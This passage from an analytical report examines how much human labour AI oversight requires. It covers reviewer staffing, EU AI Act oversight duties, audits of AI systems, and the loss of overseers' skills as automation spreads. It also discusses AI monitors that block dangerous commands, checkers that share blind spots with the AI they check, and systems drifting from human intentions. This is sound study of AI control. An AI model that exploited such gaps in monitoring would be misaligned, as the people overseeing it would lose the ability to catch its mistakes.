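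Research on AI safety has no such standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. Newer models have not clearly improved. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

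Human experts are not very consistent on this task either, so relying on them takes more than one person per decision. If each expert agrees with the label 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will agree with it about 87% of the time, a gain of 10 percentage points for three times the labour. In practice, experts tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

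These examples suggest that the routine part of oversight is easier to automate than the expert part. An AI check can compare commands with a list of forbidden actions millions of times a day. Deciding what belongs on the list, or whether a test of the check works well, is more like judging research proposals.

### What the law requires

Employers may have to keep human overseers even where an AI check performs better. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

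These duties do not apply yet. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act generally does not specify how many overseers an organisation needs. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, one trained employee could in principle oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

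Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act places weak duties on users of these systems. A supplier must build in oversight measures or tell users which ones to adopt, but the Act does not clearly require users to put elaborate measures in place. Many AI agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so an office that uses an agent to write software might have no duty under these articles to employ an overseer.

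The only official estimate of the cost of human oversight comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which put it at about €5,000 to €8,000 a year for an organisation that uses a high-risk system. At €40 an hour, that would pay for 125 to 200 hours, or at most about an eighth of a full-time job. If 10,000 organisations each used one such system, oversight would take about 800 to 1,250 full-time jobs. The Commission made this estimate before companies used AI agents widely, and an agent that acts all day could need much more oversight than a system that occasionally scores a loan application.

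Stricter rules could also make agents less worth using. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight can cost enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work without people. A legal minimum of human review therefore raises support intensity but may reduce the number of tasks that firms give to AI, so it could either increase or decrease total oversight employment.

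American commitments are looser. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed with the White House to form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

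This agreement would create few jobs. If each company hired 50 people for its team and its auditor assigned another 20, the total would be 420. Some of the companies already have safety staff they could move into the new teams, which would further reduce the number of new jobs. The total would stay about the same even if people used the companies' models ten times as much, because each company would still need one monitoring team and one auditor.

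### Reviewers, auditors and how many there are

The staffing formula covers routine reviewers, whose number depends on the volume of work. The number of experts who design oversight, test it and audit the results must be calculated separately, because their workload depends mainly on how many AI systems there are and how often they change.

Suppose a country has 500 important AI systems, auditors examine each one four times a year, and an audit takes 400 hours of expert work. The audits would take 800,000 hours a year, or 500 full-time experts working 1,600 hours each. If developers update their systems every month and each update needs an audit, the country would need 1,500 experts. In this calculation, the number of experts does not depend on how many tasks the systems perform, although more use could still add to the experts' work indirectly by exposing new kinds of failure.

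Official statistics do not count either group. The American occupational classification has no category for people who oversee AI, and it counts a doctor who reviews an AI's prescriptions as a doctor. The available counts cover specific industries and organisations, and most are at least a year old.

Content moderators are probably the largest comparable group of routine reviewers. They mostly judge what people post, but software selects much of the material they see, so the staffing formula applies to them. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted about 15,000 people moderating Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by contractors. Users and software flagged about three million items a day. If five-sevenths of the moderators worked on any given day, each had about 280 items to review, which left roughly 80 seconds per item in six productive hours.

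Working at that pace makes moderators less accurate. Barrett cites Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as admitting that moderators wrongly decided more than one case in ten, which would be at least 300,000 mistakes a day. Allowing four minutes per item would have tripled the number of moderators needed, to about 45,000. The number a company employs therefore depends on how many mistakes it will accept as well as how many cases it has.

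There are far fewer AI safety specialists. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field, about 600 of them in technical roles. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. These numbers have probably grown since, and McAleese's estimate may miss people who do similar work under other job titles.

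Most of these specialists do research or work on policy, and few audit systems already in use. Quarterly audits of the 500 systems in the example would have occupied nearly half the field in 2025, and monthly audits would have required more people than the field had.

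## Whether enough competent overseers would be trained and employed

Firms may employ fewer overseers than safety requires, because the firm that pays for a check often gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a check costs $50 and prevents a 1% chance of $20,000 in damage, which is $200 on average. A firm that would bear only a tenth of the damage gains $20 from the check, so skipping it saves the firm $30. The firm would pay for the check only if it bore more than a quarter of the damage.

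Some checks are not worth doing, whoever pays for them. If the $50 check prevented only $20 of damage on average, society would lose by employing someone to do it. Having few overseers is therefore a problem only where the missing checks would be worth more than they cost. Even firms that are willing to pay for checks need people competent to do them, and automation may remove the work through which people gain that competence.

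### Why firms may leave AI's work unchecked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, combine both problems in one model. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) A firm in the model gives a task to AI when that costs less than paying a worker. Whether to check the result is a separate decision. The firm checks only if the cost is below a budget that depends on how much a mistake would cost the firm itself. That cost is

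cost of checking = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake would come to light, and *S* is the expert's experience. If the wage is $100 an hour and experience is 10, checking a task whose mistakes take 20 hours to appear costs $200. A firm with a budget of $200 would check tasks up to that limit and leave the slower ones unchecked.

More computing power makes AI cheaper, so firms automate more tasks, including some that they cannot afford to check. Automating these unchecked tasks is profitable as long as other people bear most of the damage. Suppose AI agents do a million tasks, people check 600,000 of them, and 5% of the rest are not done as the user wanted. That leaves 20,000 bad results. If the agents do two million tasks and people still check 600,000, the number rises to 70,000.

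Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. They expect much less checking where the damage is spread over many people or appears years later. The total number of overseers could therefore grow while some harmful uses of AI had almost none.

### Whether checking stays slow and expensive

The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on the cost of checking falling more slowly than the cost of automating, a difference that Catalini and colleagues build into their equations. In the core version, computing power reduces the cost of automating but has no direct effect on the cost of checking, which depends on human experience. However, they allow for tools that reveal mistakes sooner and accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

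AI can also do the checking, as it did for many of the second readings in the Swedish mammogram trial. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility, but assume that an AI checker shares many of the blind spots of the AI it checks. They represent this with a penalty that makes AI-checked systems drift away from human intentions much faster. The case against AI checkers depends heavily on the size of this penalty, which they assumed rather than estimated.

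People can also miss the same problems that an AI checker misses. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers refused about 15% of the commands that the AI check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. A human reviewer may therefore add less independent protection than the model implies, at least when the reviewer is busy with something else.

The formula also counts time spent waiting for a mistake to appear as part of the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues include it because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. That is a reasonable way to measure cost, but the waiting does not create jobs. A doctor may take two minutes to approve a prescription whose side effects appear a year later, and an insurer could carry the risk for that year without employing another doctor.

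Another gap is that the core model takes experts' wages as given. If experts became scarce, their pay would rise and more people would have a reason to train, but the model cannot show how far this would correct the shortage. Higher pay also makes each check more expensive. If an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, each check costs about 40% more.

### Fewer junior jobs and fewer future experts

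People in many professions learn by doing routine work under someone more experienced. Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for what happens when AI takes over that work. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. In the long run, it settles at

*S* = (routine work + practice) / yearly loss.

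Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and 5% of their experience fades each year. Their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. If AI reduces routine work to 10% of their time and practice stays the same, their experience eventually falls to 4. A firm that could afford to check tasks whose mistakes take up to 20 hours to appear can then afford to check only those whose mistakes take up to eight hours.

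At that rate of loss, experience would take about 14 years to fall from 10 to 7, half of its eventual decline. A firm could cut junior jobs for several years without noticing any shortage of competent reviewers, and would then need years to train replacements.

Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who estimate that employment fell by 16% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where firms used AI to replace work rather than to assist workers. This supports the argument's first step, that junior jobs disappear, but it is too early to observe the second, a shortage of experts. Exposure to AI does not always reduce training. Diagnostic radiology is also exposed to AI, and American programmes in the field offered a record number of places in 2025.

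Experts may also train their own replacements, because each time they correct an AI system, they create data that its developer can use to improve it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", but it weakens their argument for a shortage. If the AI learns to make the same corrections, the task needs fewer experts, so demand for them could fall along with supply. A shortage would arise only if the AI took over the work that trains experts before it could replace their judgement.

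### Skills that fade without practice

Existing experts can lose their ability to oversee a machine even if no junior jobs are cut. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in chemical plants and similar industries, where operators watched an automatic process and took over when it failed. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also becomes harder to recall.

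The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual. The operator also knows little about what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practise. That would increase support labour per operator, although a plant with fewer operators could still need less training in total.

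*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much skill to maintain among its reviewers, who look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. How well they detect errors depends on the total evidence from what an untrained person can see, what skill adds, and what the checker adds.

When the checker is good, extra skill hardly improves detection. In the model, an untrained person has 0.25 units of evidence, the weaker checker adds 2.25 and the best one adds 16. One unit of skill raises detection from 47% to 59% alongside the weaker checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% alongside the best one. Skill would still be valuable when the checker failed, but the organisation has to pay for it all the time, so it maintains less skill as the checker improves.

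The table gives Gan and Gan's results for three checkers, each of which fails after a long period of working normally.

| Automated checker | Routine work people keep as practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

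This is a numerical illustration, not a measurement of any real organisation. Different assumptions about the cost of training or the speed of forgetting would change the figures. The direction of the effect could also change, because some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable.

The organisation in the illustration bears all the damage from missed errors and foresees the loss of skill, and its choice is sensible on average. If the checker is out of action a fifth of the time over a long period, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weaker one. During failures, however, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weaker one. This higher miss rate matters most if errors are concentrated in those periods, for instance because a software change both disables the checker and introduces faults.

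### Evidence from colonoscopy

The closest real test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

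*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a comparison of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

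The design cannot show that the doctors lost skill, because differences in the patients, the season or the doctors' effort could also have lowered detection. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Better doctors may have had more skill to lose, or some of those centres may have had high rates by chance in the first three months and then returned to normal.

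A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
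| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and their patients differed somewhat from those in the first.

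The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish study is closer to what would happen if an AI checker suddenly failed, because its doctors had no long period without AI in which to readjust.

AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI did better on later quality measures, but they studied only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues summarise a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection over three years. The evidence so far does not establish that using AI generally erodes doctors' skills, but it gives hospitals good reason to test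 how doctors perform without it.

### Policies that assume people can oversee algorithms

Even overseers who have kept their skills may be unable to do the job. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, of which 20 restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight.

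People overseeing automated systems can trust them too much or too little. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. An evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania was more encouraging, finding that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

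Green's evidence comes largely from algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, but a programmer can run the code an AI agent writes and see whether it works. Green's conclusion may therefore not apply equally to every kind of AI oversight. The findings still show that appointing an overseer is poor evidence that anyone will catch mistakes, so a law could create many oversight jobs without making people much safer.

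*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts much of this criticism but argues that better design could make human oversight work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to slow users down at important moments and help them understand what an agent has been doing. They also want employers to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and give them ways to maintain their skills. Claude Code users reject plans at a higher rate than single actions, which supports the idea that design matters.

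These proposals would add labour, though rotating people between oversight and other useful work would add much less than giving them long rest breaks. The proposals draw mainly on research into other kinds of automation, so their benefit for overseeing AI agents is still uncertain.

Green would rather move oversight to an earlier stage. Before a government agency could get approval to use an algorithm, it would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suited its purpose and that any human oversight would work. This would require more people to evaluate systems and perhaps fewer to review individual decisions. The number of evaluators, like the number of auditors, would depend mainly on the number of systems.

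### What it takes to keep overseers competent

The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how to keep them competent once AI does the routine work. American rules for nuclear power are more specific. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep an active licence. One who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year.

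The minimum is 56 to 60 hours a quarter, or about 15% of a full-time job. Meeting it costs the plant little because the operators are doing work the plant needs anyway. A post staffed around the clock has 273 eight-hour shifts a quarter, enough to keep 39 operators active. An organisation whose AI does all the routine work has no such shifts, so it must pay for practice separately.

Even so, giving reviewers time to practise could require few extra staff. The organisation in the staffing formula needed 278 reviewers a day for a million AI tasks. If each spent 15% of their time practising without AI, it would need 327. The increase of 49 is small compared with the 83,000 people it would take to do the tasks by hand.

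A reserve of reviewers for emergencies would cost more relative to the routine staff. Suppose an automated checker lowers the escalation rate from 1% to 0.1%, so the organisation needs only 28 reviewers until the checker fails. It could keep another 250 people in reserve, each practising for 60 hours a quarter. Their practice would take as much time as about 38 full-time jobs, bringing the total to the equivalent of 66. This works only if the 250 have other jobs that they can leave at short notice.

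Some organisations could do without a reserve by stopping the automated work during a failure. A company can suspend an AI that renews prescriptions until its checker is working again, but, as Bainbridge points out, an aircraft in the air cannot simply shut down. Reviewers could also become more cautious during a failure. In Gan and Gan's illustration, accepting false alarms on 20% of harmless cases instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% in the organisation with the best checker, but someone would have to deal with four times as many false alarms.

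Requiring a minimum amount of practice does not guarantee skill. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that it was poorly equipped to determine how often they did. Recent practice does seem to matter. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total experience was.

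Simulation can replace some of the missing practice. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that teaching fast reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to learn general strategies. For people who review AI output, an organisation could plant known errors in work it has already checked. At 10 minutes per case, a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would take one reviewer about 33 hours, nearly a week's work. It would still be too imprecise to detect a small loss of skill.

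Liability would give firms a stronger reason to pay for competent overseers. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when the intermediate checker first fails, the organisation using it detects 23% of errors if the organisation bears 30% of the damage, and 50% if it bears all the damage. But even under full liability, the organisation with the best checker detects only 21.5% when its checker first fails. A rule requiring enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during a failure would raise that organisation's costs by about 15%. Under full liability, the rule would add nothing to the other two organisations' costs, because they would already meet it.

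AI makes it harder to rely on individual firms to train new experts. Firms used to recover part of the cost of training because juniors accepted low pay and did useful routine work, but AI reduces the value of that work. A firm that trains someone anyway may lose them to a competitor. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good and to support new ways of gaining experience.

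Training specialist auditors need not be expensive. Suppose a country needs 1,500 of them, as in the earlier example of monthly audits, and 10% leave each year. If training takes four years, the country needs 150 new trainees a year and has about 600 in training at any time. At $100,000 a year each, the trainees would cost $60 million a year, plus the time of the experts who teach them. But the first group would not qualify until four years after the funding began, and by then each AI system would have had 48 monthly updates.
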